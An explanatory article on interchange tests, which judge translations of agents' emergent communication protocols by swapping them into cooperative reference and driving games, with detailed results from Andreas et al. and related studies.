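# Testing translations of machine-invented messages by swapping them into cooperative games

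## How an interchange test works

An interchange test is a way to judge a translation of messages that artificial agents have invented. Agents that train together on a shared task can develop their own system of signals without being given a human language. Researchers also call this machine-invented protocol emergent language or emergent communication, and human readers usually can't understand it. To test a translation, a researcher takes a cooperative game that the agents already play, replaces the original message with its translation, and measures how well the team does. The test also runs in the other direction, with a person's words translated into a message for an agent.

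The games go back to a signaling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. One player observes the state of the world and sends a signal, the other acts on that signal, and both want the same outcome. *ReferentialGym* (Denamganaï and Walker, 2020) traces the many current variants to Lewis's game. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications on the subject and dates its upsurge to 2016–2018, when researchers turned to training the players by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward).

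### How two agents arrive at a private protocol

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) ran an early experiment of that wave, described in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*. They drew two photographs at random from a collection covering 463 everyday concepts and marked one as the target. One neural network, the speaker, received both pictures, was told which was the target, and sent a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100 to another network, the listener. The listener received the same pictures in random order and chose one. Both networks received a reward of 1 if the choice was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The symbols had no meaning at the outset, and the reward was the only training signal.

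At first the speaker's symbols carry no meaning and the listener guesses. After each correct guess, the learning rule makes the speaker more likely to send that symbol for that sort of picture, and the listener more likely to choose that sort of picture when it receives that symbol. These small adjustments add up to a shared convention. After 50,000 training games, every pair succeeded in 99 or 100 percent of test rounds, but their conventions varied a good deal. One design of speaker used up to 58 different symbols, while another used only two, which seemed to stand roughly for living and non-living things. There was no pressure to find more symbols because two were enough to win.

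The agents in *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) send each other vectors of 64 real numbers rather than symbols. The training signal passes back through the channel, so the listener's errors directly adjust what the speaker sends. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other must cross an intersection without colliding. The vectors might carry exact coordinates at every step, or they might only signal when a car enters and leaves. Either strategy could win, and the numbers alone don't show which one the cars use.

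A protocol that develops this way is private to the pair that developed it. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker on reward alone in a game with two similar pictures. Its training partner picked the right picture 98 percent of the time, but human listeners managed only 50 percent, no better than guessing. A protocol can be private even when the messages are good English. In a variant of the experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target. In one round it sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the trained listener still picked correctly. The phrase had apparently acquired a further meaning for the two networks that human listeners did not know.

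In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) ran the same game from several random starting points and trained a translation system on each resulting protocol. The system's performance on a given picture in one run had almost no correlation with its performance on that picture in another, which they read as a sign that every run had produced its own language.

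Ordinary machine translation learns from parallel text, the same content in two languages, which has to be produced by someone who knows both. Nobody can produce it for English and an agent's 64-number vectors. One could pair an agent's message with what a person says in the same situation, but Andreas and colleagues point out that the two messages need not serve the same purpose. When a person types "in the intersection", the agent may be reporting a move from one grid square to the next.

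The problem has returned in a new form with agents built on large language models. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, surveys eighteen methods by which such agents pass each other internal states instead of text. These channels can carry more and may save time, but people cannot read them. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to invent a concise language for describing flags, then had 15 people pick the described flag out of ten. People were right 85 percent of the time with plain English of up to five words and 43 percent with single invented words. A second copy of GPT-4o, which also had not seen the lexicon, scored 97 percent with English and 71 percent with the invented words. Some of the drop must come from using one word instead of up to five, but people lost 42 points and the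 model lost only 26. These agents can write out a glossary when asked ("Sunface", for a flag with a sun on blue and white stripes), but networks that learned from reward alone cannot.

### The parts of the test

Most interchange tests use a reference game like the picture game above, in which a speaker sees a target and sends a message, and a listener must pick the target from several candidates. (Many papers call them the sender and receiver.) Denamganaï and Walker catalogue variants that differ in whether the speaker also sees the wrong candidates, how long a message may be, whether the listener can reply, and how similar the candidates are. These differences affect how hard the game is, and so how much a translation has to convey.

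The translator is any procedure, even a simple dictionary, that converts machine messages to natural language or the reverse. A native pair is a speaker and listener who share a language and need no translator. A mixed pair uses different languages and communicates only through the translator. Andreas and colleagues call these arrangements monolingual and bilingual. The task score is the team's accuracy, reward or completion rate over many rounds.

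The score reflects the translation only if two conditions hold. The translator should work from the message alone, because if it could also see the target, it could name the target without using the message. Both players should also stay unchanged during the test. A speaker and listener who keep training through the translator may settle on new conventions, as the pair with the hat did, and the score would then measure how well they had adapted.

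### One round in each direction

In a hypothetical game, a screen shows two patches of colour, one olive and one rose. Both players see both patches, but the order can differ between players. The speaker is an agent trained with another agent, and the listener is a person who has never interacted with either.

The agent learns that olive is the target. It sends its message, which in this example is only three numbers long: 0.9, −1.3, 0.2. In training, this vector would have gone straight to the partner agent. Now the translator intercepts it and returns the English word that fits it best, "olive". The person reads the word and clicks on one of the patches. The team scores 1 if it is the olive patch and 0 otherwise.

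The test works the same way however the translator finds its word. The best-known method looks for the word that would lead a listener to the same beliefs about what the speaker saw as the original message would, but the test could also be run on a dictionary written by hand.

A single round is weak evidence, because a person who ignores the message still clicks correctly half the time. So the researcher plays many rounds with fresh colours. If the team gets 170 of 200 rounds right, the task score is 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.025. The score also depends on how hard the colours are to tell apart. If the translator had returned "green", the person could easily have chosen between olive and rose but would have had to guess between olive and lime. A vague translator will therefore pass a test made up mostly of easy pairs.

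The same rounds should also be run with the translator's output scrambled, for instance by substituting a random word. This gives the floor, the score when messages carry no usable information, which is about 0.5 in this game. A high score alone cannot show that the message was responsible for it. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), an audit of language-model agents that exchange internal states, also argues for controlled comparisons between messages, because it found that similar overall effects hid opposing components.

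In the reverse direction, the person sends the message. The target is now the rose patch, and the person types "rose". The translator searches a stored set of vectors that the agent's old partner sent during training and returns the one that best matches the word. The agent processes that vector exactly as it would a message from its partner, and chooses a patch. Scoring is the same as before, but the translator must now find a vector to which the agent will respond correctly, and the agent cannot ask for clarification.

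### The grid of speakers and listeners

An agent or a human can fill each role, so there are four possible teams. The grid shows accuracies from the real colour game, also with two candidates, that Andreas, Dragan and Klein report in their slides for *Translating Neuralese*. Their human listener was simulated by a small model fitted to human data.

| | Agent speaker | Human speaker |
|---|---|---|
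| **Agent listener** | Native pair, no translator: 1.00 | Mixed pair, words translated into vectors: 0.73 |
| **Human listener** | Mixed pair, vectors translated into words: 0.86 | Native pair, no translator: 0.83 |

Only the mixed pairs need a translator, so only their scores measure its quality. With random translations, both mixed pairs fell to 0.50. The native pairs provide the upper comparison. Each mixed pair shares its speaker with one native pair and its listener with the other. When the agent speaks to a human, the mixed pair scores 0.86. The agent's messages score 1.00 with a listener who knows the protocol, and the human listener scores 0.83 with ordinary human colour words. How good 0.86 looks depends on which of these is used as the ceiling. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the mixed pair outscored the human pair because the agent had found a better way of dividing up colours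 than the people in their data.

A native pair's score is a fair comparison for a mixed pair only if both play under the same conditions. In the 2020 picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues, human listeners working from human captions were right on difficult pairs of pictures 81 percent of the time when the speaker had to pick a caption without seeing the other picture, and 97 percent of the time when the speaker could see both and pick a caption that told them apart. The fair comparison for a mixed pair whose speaker sees both pictures is therefore the 97 percent score.

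In an early swap of this kind, Lazaridou and colleagues (2016) gave their speaker extra training in naming objects, so that each of its symbols had an English label. They then showed people the label in place of the symbol. People chose the right picture 68 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The sample contained only rounds in which the trained listener had already succeeded, so the original speaker and listener had a 100 percent success rate by construction. In some successful rounds, people had to infer the picture from a related word. For a stretch of sea, the speaker sent "dolphin", and all ten people who saw that pair of pictures chose correctly.

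Researchers can also fill the human cells with live participants on equal terms. In the experiment behind *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (2021), each participant played both speaker and listener, with partners who might be people or trained agents, and did not learn which. The mixed cells need no translator when agents already use human language, as they did in that study. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, favour this approach. They train agents from the start to produce and understand descriptions in a human-defined language, and report that such agents outperform ones that invent their own. Training agents this way does not help researchers translate a protocol that already exists.

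### Why score use instead of comparing texts

Translations are usually graded against a reference translation, but machine-invented protocols seldom have one, so Levy and colleagues had to use captions of the pictures instead. Their best setting scored 9.2 out of 100 on BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap, compared with 0.07 for messages from untrained agents, so the translations clearly captured some of the content. But a message may not be about the same things as the caption. If the agents were signalling the camera angle or the background, as the researchers suspect they did in the hardest comparisons, a faithful translation would score badly. They propose translating the English back into the protocol and letting the original listener judge the result, which comes close to an interchange test.

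Even between human languages, where reference translations exist, a translation can resemble the reference and still fail to do what the message was meant to do. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, Haznitrama and Oh (2026) found that, among the translations by one strong model that standard metrics placed in their top quarter, 10 to 12 percent met no more than 60 percent of the requirements on a checklist of what the utterance had to accomplish. A language model did the marking, so this is evidence about judged success. In *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) had Portuguese speakers answer questions about a translated request. The readers' accuracy predicted the English-speaking senders' ratings of the translation's usability much better than standard metrics did, though some of this link arose because the senders saw the question results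 before giving their final ratings.

The other reason is practical. One purpose of translation that Andreas and colleagues list in their slides is working alongside autonomous systems, and the task score measures success at that directly. Two other purposes they list, diagnosing the agents' errors and learning from their solutions, require knowing what a message means. A team can succeed without that knowledge, so the researchers added a belief test, which checks whether the listener correctly infers what the speaker observed.

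## Machine messages translated for a listener who uses human language

When an agent speaks and a person listens, the translator has to replace each vector with a phrase that the person can act on. Andreas and colleagues started this line of work in 2017. They had one set of messages that agents sent each other and a separate set of words that people used for the same kinds of colours, birds and driving situations, but no record that matched a vector with a phrase. Because both kinds of message depend on what the speaker sees, the translator can compare them by what each would lead a listener to believe the speaker sees.

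They compared messages by what the listener would believe on receiving them, rather than by what the listener would do. They chose this because a phrase can lead to the right action through a false belief, and they wanted users to understand the agents as well as work with them.

### From a message to a belief

Call the speaker's observation *a*, the listener's observation *b* and the message *z*. In the colour game, *b* is the two patches, and *a* is the same two patches plus the knowledge of which one is the target. A listener who receives *z* can consider each thing the speaker might have seen and ask how likely the speaker would then be to send *z*. Bayes' rule turns those likelihoods into a belief, written β:

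β(z, b) = p(a | z, b) = p(z | a) · p(a, b) / Σ p(z | a′) · p(a′, b)

The sum runs over every observation *a′* the speaker might have had. The rules of the game determine p(a, b), which is how often observations *a* and *b* occur together. The term p(z | a) is how often the speaker sends *z* when it sees *a*. The result is a full set of probabilities, such as 90 percent for one patch and 10 percent for the other.

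The habits have to be learned from data. An agent's messages depend partly on its memory of earlier steps, so Andreas and colleagues trained a small extra network to imitate them from the current observation alone. They had added random noise to the channel during training, so the same observation produces a cluster of nearby vectors instead of a single one, and p(z | a) varies smoothly. For people, a network of the same design learned which words go with which observations.

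The translator chose human phrases from a fixed list and could not compose new ones. The list held every colour word that occurred at least five times in the data, the 50 most frequent two-word phrases from bird descriptions, and every driving message that players sent more than three times.

### Choosing the phrase

A good translation *z′* should lead to the same belief as *z*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

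KL(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(a) · log [β(a) / β′(a)]

It is zero when the two beliefs are identical and grows as they move apart. A phrase might match a vector in one round and not in another, so the criterion, which they call *q*, is the expected divergence over situations:

q(z, z′) = E[ KL( β(z, b) ‖ β(z′, b) ) | z, z′ ]

The condition after the bar means that a situation counts for more if the agent would be likely to send *z* in it and a person would be likely to say *z′*. An exact calculation would have to go through every possible observation of both players, which is rarely feasible. The translator estimates it by sampling:

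1. Draw a situation from the game: what the speaker sees and what the listener sees.
2. Draw several other things that the speaker might have seen, given what the listener sees.
3. Work out how the vector divides belief among the true observation and these alternatives, do the same for the candidate phrase, and take the divergence between the two.
4. Weight the result by how likely the vector and the phrase are in that situation, and average over many situations.

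The translator repeats this for every phrase on the list and returns the one with the lowest *q*. A given vector therefore always gets the same phrase, whichever candidates are on the screen. Andreas and colleagues prove that a low *q* also limits how much reward a rational listener can lose through the translation.

They compared this belief-matching translator with a "direct" one modelled on conventional machine translation. The direct translator picks the phrase with the highest p(z′ | z), which is the phrase people use most often in the states where the agent sends the vector z. To estimate this probability, they ran the agent in states that people had already labelled and paired the vectors it sent with those labels.

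### An example where the two translators disagree

Suppose that the patches are olive and lime, and each is the target half the time. The agent sends a vector *m* in 90 percent of rounds with an olive target and in 10 percent of rounds with a lime target. People call the olive patch "green" 60 percent of the time, "olive" 32 percent and "lime" 8 percent. For the lime patch they say "green" 60 percent of the time, "lime" 32 percent and "olive" 8 percent. (All these numbers are invented.)

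| Candidate word | How often people say it in states where the agent sends *m* | Belief in olive after the word | Divergence from *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| olive | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| lime | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.15 |

The direct translator returns "green", the most common word. A person who reads "green" learns nothing about which patch is the target and has to guess. The belief-matching translator returns "olive", because *m* leaves a listener 90 percent sure that the target is olive, and "olive" is the word that produces the closest belief. The person clicks on the olive patch and is right 90 percent of the time, as often as the agent's own partner.

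The divergence also penalises a word for being too definite. A word that left the person 99.9 percent sure of olive would score 0.37, as badly as "green", because it would nearly rule out the lime patch, which *m* left possible. But in the game that word would do exactly as well as "olive".

If the game also has an equal number of rounds with olive and rose patches, and *m*, "green" and "olive" are never used for rose, both words identify the target perfectly in those rounds. Averaged over all rounds, *q* is about 0.19 for "green" and 0.02 for "olive", so the choice stays the same, but only the olive-and-lime rounds distinguish the two words. In a game with no lime patch, both would score zero and the translator would have no reason to prefer either, because it can only separate words using distinctions that arise in the game.

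The same difference matters when people follow several strategies. Some drivers report their absolute position and others their position relative to something else; some people tell colours apart by lightness and others by hue. If an agent's strategy matches that of a small group, the direct translator will still tend to return the majority's phrase. Andreas and colleagues show that belief matching finds the small group's phrases, provided that different groups use different phrases and only that group's phrases match the agent's beliefs. However, this relies on rare words, for which there is little data. The method assumes beforehand that all phrases are equally common, so a colour word that occurs five times starts with the same weight as "green".

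### What the listener scored

Andreas and colleagues tested both translators, and a third that returned a random phrase, on a simulated human listener. The simulated listener agreed with real people's judgments 77 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the game. In every game the listener chose between two possibilities, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Game | Random phrase | Direct | Belief-matching | Human speakers' own words | Agent pair, no translator |
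|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Birds | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Driving (belief test) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The agents' messages and the listener are the same in the first three columns of scores, so the differences come from the choice of phrase. The belief-matching translator scores 14 points higher than the direct translator for colours and 18 points higher for birds. For birds, the direct translator hardly improves on guessing, possibly because the most common phrases about birds fit most birds. The belief-matching translations suggest that the agents told birds apart by coarse features such as size and colour.

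The driving result is much weaker. The listener saw a translated message and two possible states of the speaker's car, and had to choose which one the message came from. Belief matching scored 0.57, compared with 0.50 for guessing, and the study gives no error margins. The direct translator scored below guessing.

The game is part of the difficulty. A state combines a car's position, heading, destination and road layout, and the listener identified it only 77 percent of the time even when given human messages with no translator. The human data were also limited. Pairs of paid workers played 382 games, of which 282 were available for training, using messages of one to three words. They sent a little over 2,000 messages, or between five and six a game, while each agent sends a vector at every step. Many of those vectors may have no human counterpart, because a person would have said nothing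 at that moment.

In the colour and bird games, the listener's only task is to work out what the speaker saw, so the belief test and the task score are the same. In the driving game they differ, and translations from agent to human language were tested only on belief. No real or simulated person in the study drove a car using these translations. The driving rewards that Andreas and colleagues report come from replaying human messages to an agent.

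### How a translation can beat a human speaker

The translated colour messages scored three points higher than people's own words. The invented example above shows how the agent's better way of dividing up colours could cause this. With an olive target, a human speaker says "green" 60 percent of the time, which leaves the listener to guess, "olive" 32 percent of the time, and the misleading "lime" 8 percent of the time. A native human pair would win 62 percent of the olive-and-lime rounds. Suppose the agent sends a second vector whenever it does not send *m*, and the translator renders that vector as "lime". The mixed pair then wins 90 percent. The listener knows the same English in both cases, but hears "olive" where a person would usually have said "green".

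A good strategy keeps its advantage only if the translator chooses words that convey it. With the direct translator, the same agent's messages scored 0.72, well below the human speakers.

The comparison may also have been somewhat unfair to the human speakers. The agent saw both patches and could choose a message to separate them, whereas the human data match words with individual colours. A person who called a patch "green" was not trying to distinguish it from a lime patch beside it. People who could see both candidates might well have scored higher than 0.83, as the captions did in the 2020 picture game when the speaker saw both pictures. The 0.83 score is therefore not a limit on what this listener could achieve with English words. The bird game has the same mismatch, since its human phrases describe single images, but its translations fell two points short of the human speakers.

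### Symbols that come with labels

The year before, Lazaridou and colleagues had shown an agent's messages to people without inferring a translation. Their speaker alternated at random between playing the picture game and naming photographs from 100 labelled categories, using the same 100 symbols for both, so a lookup table from symbol to label could translate its messages. When the target belonged to one of the labelled categories, the speaker sent exactly the right label in 47 percent of 632 pairs, compared with 1 percent by chance.

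The test with people was harder than that, and they chose the right picture 68 percent of the time. It used 298 pairs of regions cut from everyday photographs, and ten people judged each pair. The expressions that people had used to describe the pictures included at least one of the 100 label words in only 25 of the pairs. In the rest, the speaker usually had to use a word that fitted indirectly, such as "fence" for a patch of land, which eight people out of ten understood.

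The 68 percent figure, from nearly 3,000 judgments, is clearly better than guessing, but it doesn't quite measure performance in the game. The researchers sampled about three rounds per symbol, regardless of how often the speaker used it, so the figure is an average over the vocabulary rather than over ordinary play. They also asked people which picture was most related to the word. People who knew that a partner had chosen the word to distinguish these two pictures might have reasoned differently about "fence". The method also requires training the speaker on labels, so it can't translate a protocol that already exists.

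### Translations without a listener

Levy and colleagues worked with existing protocols, and with whole sentences instead of single words. Their speaker saw one photograph and sent six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and the listener had to pick that photograph out of ten. They ran four versions of the game, each with a different way of choosing the nine wrong photographs. These ranged from random photographs to ones in the same category as the target, such as other giraffes when the target was a giraffe.

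The translator was a language model trained on English, then trained further on the agents' messages and a separate collection of English captions, with no message matched to a caption. It translated messages into English and back, and English sentences into messages and back, and learned to recover the original. It also learned to repair sentences with shuffled or missing words.

They graded each translation against five human captions of the target and kept the best match. Besides BLEU, they used METEOR, which also counts synonyms and related word forms as matches. A third measure used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to compare the translation with the picture.

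| Wrong pictures in the game | Trained listener, ten pictures | BLEU | METEOR | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.2% | 6.9 | 0.289 | 0.183 |
| Each from a different category | 78.4% | 9.2 | 0.310 | 0.191 |
| Same broad group (giraffe and cow) | 77.4% | 6.1 | 0.276 | 0.176 |
| Same category | 70.5% | 7.4 | 0.295 | 0.180 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.151 |

The trained agents score higher than the untrained ones on every measure, but it is harder to say how much of the messages the translations capture. Real captions reach a CLIP similarity of 0.29, and the best translations close less than a third of the gap between the untrained baseline and that score. For comparison, Levy and colleagues ran the same system on Chinese captions and got a BLEU score of 5.7, lower than for any of the agent protocols. The system translated one Chinese caption about two zebras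 on a grassland as a herd of elephants in a lush green field.

They did not give the translations to a listener. A simple test would be to show a person the same ten pictures and the translated message, then count correct choices. Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy, and the trained listener's 70 to 80 percent would show how much the original message conveyed to its intended recipient.

The swap would show which translation errors lead the listener to the wrong picture. In one of their examples, the human caption describes a woman on a court with a tennis racket, and the translation is nearly identical but says "man". If the other nine pictures show things like a fire hydrant or a sandwich, the listener will still choose correctly. If they all show tennis players, the mistake could send the listener to the wrong one. Another translation adds "and a mouse" to a table with a laptop, probably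 because the system had learned how long captions usually are. A caption-based score always penalises an invented detail like this, but it misleads a listener only if it fits another picture better.

A listener might also rank the four games differently. When all ten pictures contain giraffes, a translation that gets only "giraffe" right wouldn't help the listener pick the target, but it would still share words with the captions and resemble the picture. The same-category game has the second-highest BLEU score, which may be partly because its translations name the category. A researcher could easily use CLIP as a first listener by having it compare each translation with all ten pictures and pick the closest, instead of averaging the translations' similarity to their targets.

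A small project, UniReps' *Neural Babel*, shows how far the two kinds of score can differ. A speaker network saw five objects, some of them selected by a rule such as "red and circle", and sent 12 numbers to a listener, which decided for one object at a time whether it belonged to the selection. The listener was right 99.6 percent of the time. The translator, trained on messages paired with the true rules, produced exactly the right rule in 38 percent of cases. Because different rules can select the same objects, the translated rule selected the right set slightly more often, in 43 percent of cases. Most of the failures were outputs that were not valid rules, which made up 39 percent of all translations. Of the valid rules, 71 percent selected the right objects. The project gives no score for scrambled translations, so some of these successes may be luck.

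### Text in place of vectors between language models

Some agents built on language models now pass each other internal states, so the same swap can be tried with them. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to running it. One model writes a plan for a household task in a text-based simulator and sends the internal states it produced while writing to a second model, which acts on them. In one variant, the second model received the written plan instead of the states.

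With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the actor, the pair completed 70.5 percent of familiar tasks using internal states, 64.3 percent using the written plan and 62.1 percent with no message. When the internal states came from a different task, the pair completed 61.4 percent. The written plan made almost no difference on unfamiliar tasks, where the pair completed 62.4 percent with it, 62.2 percent with no message and 65.4 percent with internal states. With a Llama model, the pair did slightly worse on familiar tasks with the plan than with no message.

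These are real task scores for text put in place of vectors, but they don't measure how well a translator works, because the sender wrote the plan while it produced the states, and nobody derived the plan from them. The listener was not neutral either, because Du and colleagues had trained it to respond differently to the right states than to the wrong ones, and had mixed in plan text mainly to keep training stable. A model that they fine-tuned on complete written plans reached 67.1 percent on familiar tasks, so the listener's training probably explains some of the text's low scores. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) swapped in vectors from other questions and found large effects on accuracy, but they left a comparison with text to future work.

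Other researchers also derive text from a model's internal states and score it by how well it serves a task, though without a cooperating pair. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), one model reconstructs a short passage from a single internal vector of another, and a third model answers questions about the passage using only the reconstruction. With vectors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the paper's best system scored 0.62 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method, which answers directly from the vector.

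That gain came from training the translator on the reader's success. The training also raised the share of reconstructions that consisted largely of repeated phrases from 1.5 percent to 37 percent. The model that answered the test questions had also supplied the training rewards. Zhao and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the text helps this reader, but a person might find it harder to use than the score suggests.

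*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) applied the reference game to a similar tool, in which one network explains an internal vector in English and another rebuilds the vector from the explanation. The rebuilding network served as the listener and had to rank the true explanation of a given vector above false ones. It succeeded in all 320 comparisons when the false explanations described vectors from other conversations. Its success rate fell to 60 percent, with a standard error of 7 points across 35 cases, when the false explanations differed from the true one in a single claim. That rate is hard to distinguish from guessing.

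One possible cause was a private code, since the two networks had trained together and could have given English phrases their own meanings, as the pair with the hat did. To test this, Denamganaï had an unrelated model reword the explanations. The vectors rebuilt from the new wording moved only 2 percent of the distance to another vector's explanation, so a private code does not seem to be the problem. The training had rewarded explanations only for leading back to the right vector, not for ruling out a close but false alternative.

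## Human-language messages given to machine agents

When a person writes to an agent, the translator has to find a vector that the agent can act on. Belief matching works in this direction too, but it searches the agents' stored vectors instead of the list of phrases. Because the listener is the trained agent, nobody has to build a simulated person to receive the message.

Andreas and colleagues ran this test for all three of their games. The last column shows how their simulated human listener scored when given people's words without a translator.

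| Game | Random vector | Direct | Belief-matching | Agent pair | Human pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Birds | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Driving (belief test) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

With belief matching, the agents scored 13 points lower on colours and 15 points lower on birds than the simulated human did when the agents were speaking. On driving they scored 4 points higher, but that difference is too small to support a conclusion.

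### Why people's words helped the agents less

Much of the gap probably comes from the speakers, because a translator cannot add information that the speaker left out. In the invented example with olive and lime patches, people usually say "green" for either patch, while the agent has a separate vector for each. The translator can turn "olive" into the olive vector and "lime" into the lime vector, but "green" fits both equally badly, so whichever vector it returns, the agent will choose the right patch half the time. The team therefore wins 62 percent of these rounds, the same as two people would, compared with 90 percent when the agent speaks and the person listens.

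This suggests comparing each mixed pair with the native pair that has the same speaker. When an agent rather than the simulated human received people's words, scores fell by 10 points on colours, 17 on birds and 16 on driving. When the simulated human rather than an agent received the agents' messages, scores fell by 14 points on colours, 20 on birds and 28 on driving. So the translator did not do obviously worse with human words, although scores with human speakers started lower and had less room to fall.

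The guarantee that Andreas and colleagues prove makes the same comparison. It applies to a simplified game with one message and one action, and to a rational listener, meaning one that picks the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let *D* be the average divergence between the belief that the original message produces and the belief that the translation produces. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, two beliefs that diverge by *D* can disagree by at most √(D/2) about the probability of any event, and so by at most √(D/2) about the expected reward of any action. The listener can suffer from this twice, by overrating the action it takes and by underrating the best one. The most it can lose is therefore

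2 · √(D/2) = √(2D)

compared with a listener who knows the speaker's language. If *D* is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. If *D* is 0.5, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. Andreas and colleagues regard rationality in this sense as a weak requirement that most flexible models will meet after training, so the guarantee suits an agent listener fairly well. But it only promises a score near that of the human pair. It gives no reason to expect the 1.00 that the agents reach among themselves.

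The direct translator also came much closer to belief matching in this direction, trailing by 3 points on colours and 5 on birds, compared with 14 and 18 when agents spoke. Its weakness was that it preferred common, vague words like "green". The agents saw both candidates and earned their reward by telling them apart, so they had little reason to develop a vague message for it to choose. In the invented example, both translators turn "olive" into the same vector.

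People's words also lost points when translated for the agent, perhaps partly because some phrases have no good counterpart among the vectors. If a person mentions the shape of a bird's beak, there may be no vector for it, since the agents seem to have relied on coarser features. A person who receives an odd phrase can use general knowledge to guess what the speaker meant, as people did with "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, but the agent can use only what it learned in the game. The translator also returns the same vector for a word whichever patches are on the screen, while the agent may have learned to interpret a vector differently depending on the two patches shown.

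### Replaying a recorded driver

A single message tests only whether the agent can work out what the speaker saw. Andreas and colleagues used their driving game to test whether an agent could also act on a person's messages. The game had five road layouts, each on an eight-by-eight grid. At each step a driver could go forward, go back, turn left, turn right or wait.

Each test used one of the 100 games between people that were kept out of the translator's training data. A trained agent drove one of the two cars and chose its own moves, while the other car repeated the recorded person's moves exactly. Whenever that person had sent a message in the original game, the translator turned it into a vector and passed it to the agent. The replayed car ignored anything the agent sent back.

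This has two advantages over a simulated partner. The words and moves come from people who were trying to avoid a crash, and every translator is tested on the same games, so one translator can't outscore another because it had a more helpful partner.

But drivers passing each other have to respond to each other, and a recorded driver can't respond to the agent. Suppose the recorded driver wrote "you first" and waited three steps while the original partner crossed. If the agent is slower and reaches the intersection on the fourth step, the recorded car will pull out in front of it, which lowers the agent's score even though the translation was perfect. A live driver would have seen that the agent hadn't crossed yet, or asked. The message may also have been a reply to something the original partner wrote but the agent didn't.

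The opposite error is possible as well. The recorded moves fitted around the original partner's car, so an agent that happens to drive as that partner did can get through without understanding a word. A very cautious agent that waits for the road to clear might do so too. For this reason the runs with random vectors matter even more here than in the colour game. (Belief matching earned the agents more reward on average than random vectors did, but they completed the task about as often.)

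Another difficulty is that people sent messages much less often than the agents do. An agent that has never had a quiet partner may handle the gaps between messages badly, even if the translations are good.

The replay also tests communication in only one direction, from the human to the agent. If the agent reported that it was about to enter the intersection, the recorded driver could not brake in response. Only the agent can adjust, so the test measures how well it adapts to a person whose actions are fixed. Andreas and colleagues similarly describe the test as measuring both the translator and the agent's ability to accommodate a real person.

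### English descriptions for trained listeners

The agents in these games had developed their vectors without any contact with English. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) exposed their agents to a little English during training and then tested them on descriptions by people. The speaker saw a photograph from one of ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles, and sent three numbers to the listener. The listener had to choose between that photograph and one from a different class.

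The researchers mixed 100 examples into the ordinary training rounds to show the speaker which vector to send for a given picture. They took these vectors from an embedding of the class name, which is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For the test, online workers described the photographs, and the researchers passed the embeddings of these descriptions to the listener. The embedding model therefore served as the translator, and it could handle whole sentences that nobody had listed beforehand.

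The researchers trained 120 teams of each main design, each with one animal and one vehicle left out. In one design the speaker could send any vector, and in the other it had to choose from a fixed set of ten.

| Message that the listener received | Any vector, familiar classes | Any vector, new classes | Fixed set, familiar classes | Fixed set, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From its own trained speaker | 91% | 68% | 93% | 66% |
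| Embedding of the class name | 91% | 55% | 93% | 58% |
| Embedding of a person's description | 73% | 53% | 70% | 56% |

On familiar classes, accuracy fell from about 92 percent with the names the agents had trained on to about 72 percent with free descriptions. On new classes, where the listener faced both an unfamiliar kind of picture and an unfamiliar message, the descriptions beat guessing by only 3 to 6 points, though this is unlikely to be luck given standard errors of 0.6 points.

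Tucker and colleagues describe the scores on familiar classes as accuracy in one place and mean reward in another, and how good the scores are depends on which is right. The reward is 1 for a correct choice, 0.75 for confusing two animals or two vehicles, and 0 for confusing an animal with a vehicle. With five animals and three vehicles, and all pairs of classes equally common, a listener that guesses will be right half the time but get a mean reward of about 0.67. People's descriptions therefore helped a good deal if the 70 and 73 percent are accuracies, but very little if they are mean rewards. For new classes, accuracy and mean reward are the same, because the two classes are always an animal and a vehicle, so the reward for a wrong choice is always 0.

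In a follow-up, some of the same researchers studied how detailed a protocol should be if English speakers are to use it. A more detailed protocol lets agents tell more things apart. In *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022) found that teams of a simulated English speaker and a trained listener improved as the agents' protocol became more complex, but only until it was about as complex as English.

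Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, describe such a test in more detail. They trained agents to maximise

λ_U · E[U] − λ_I · E[KL(m ‖ m̂)] − λ_C · I(m; w)

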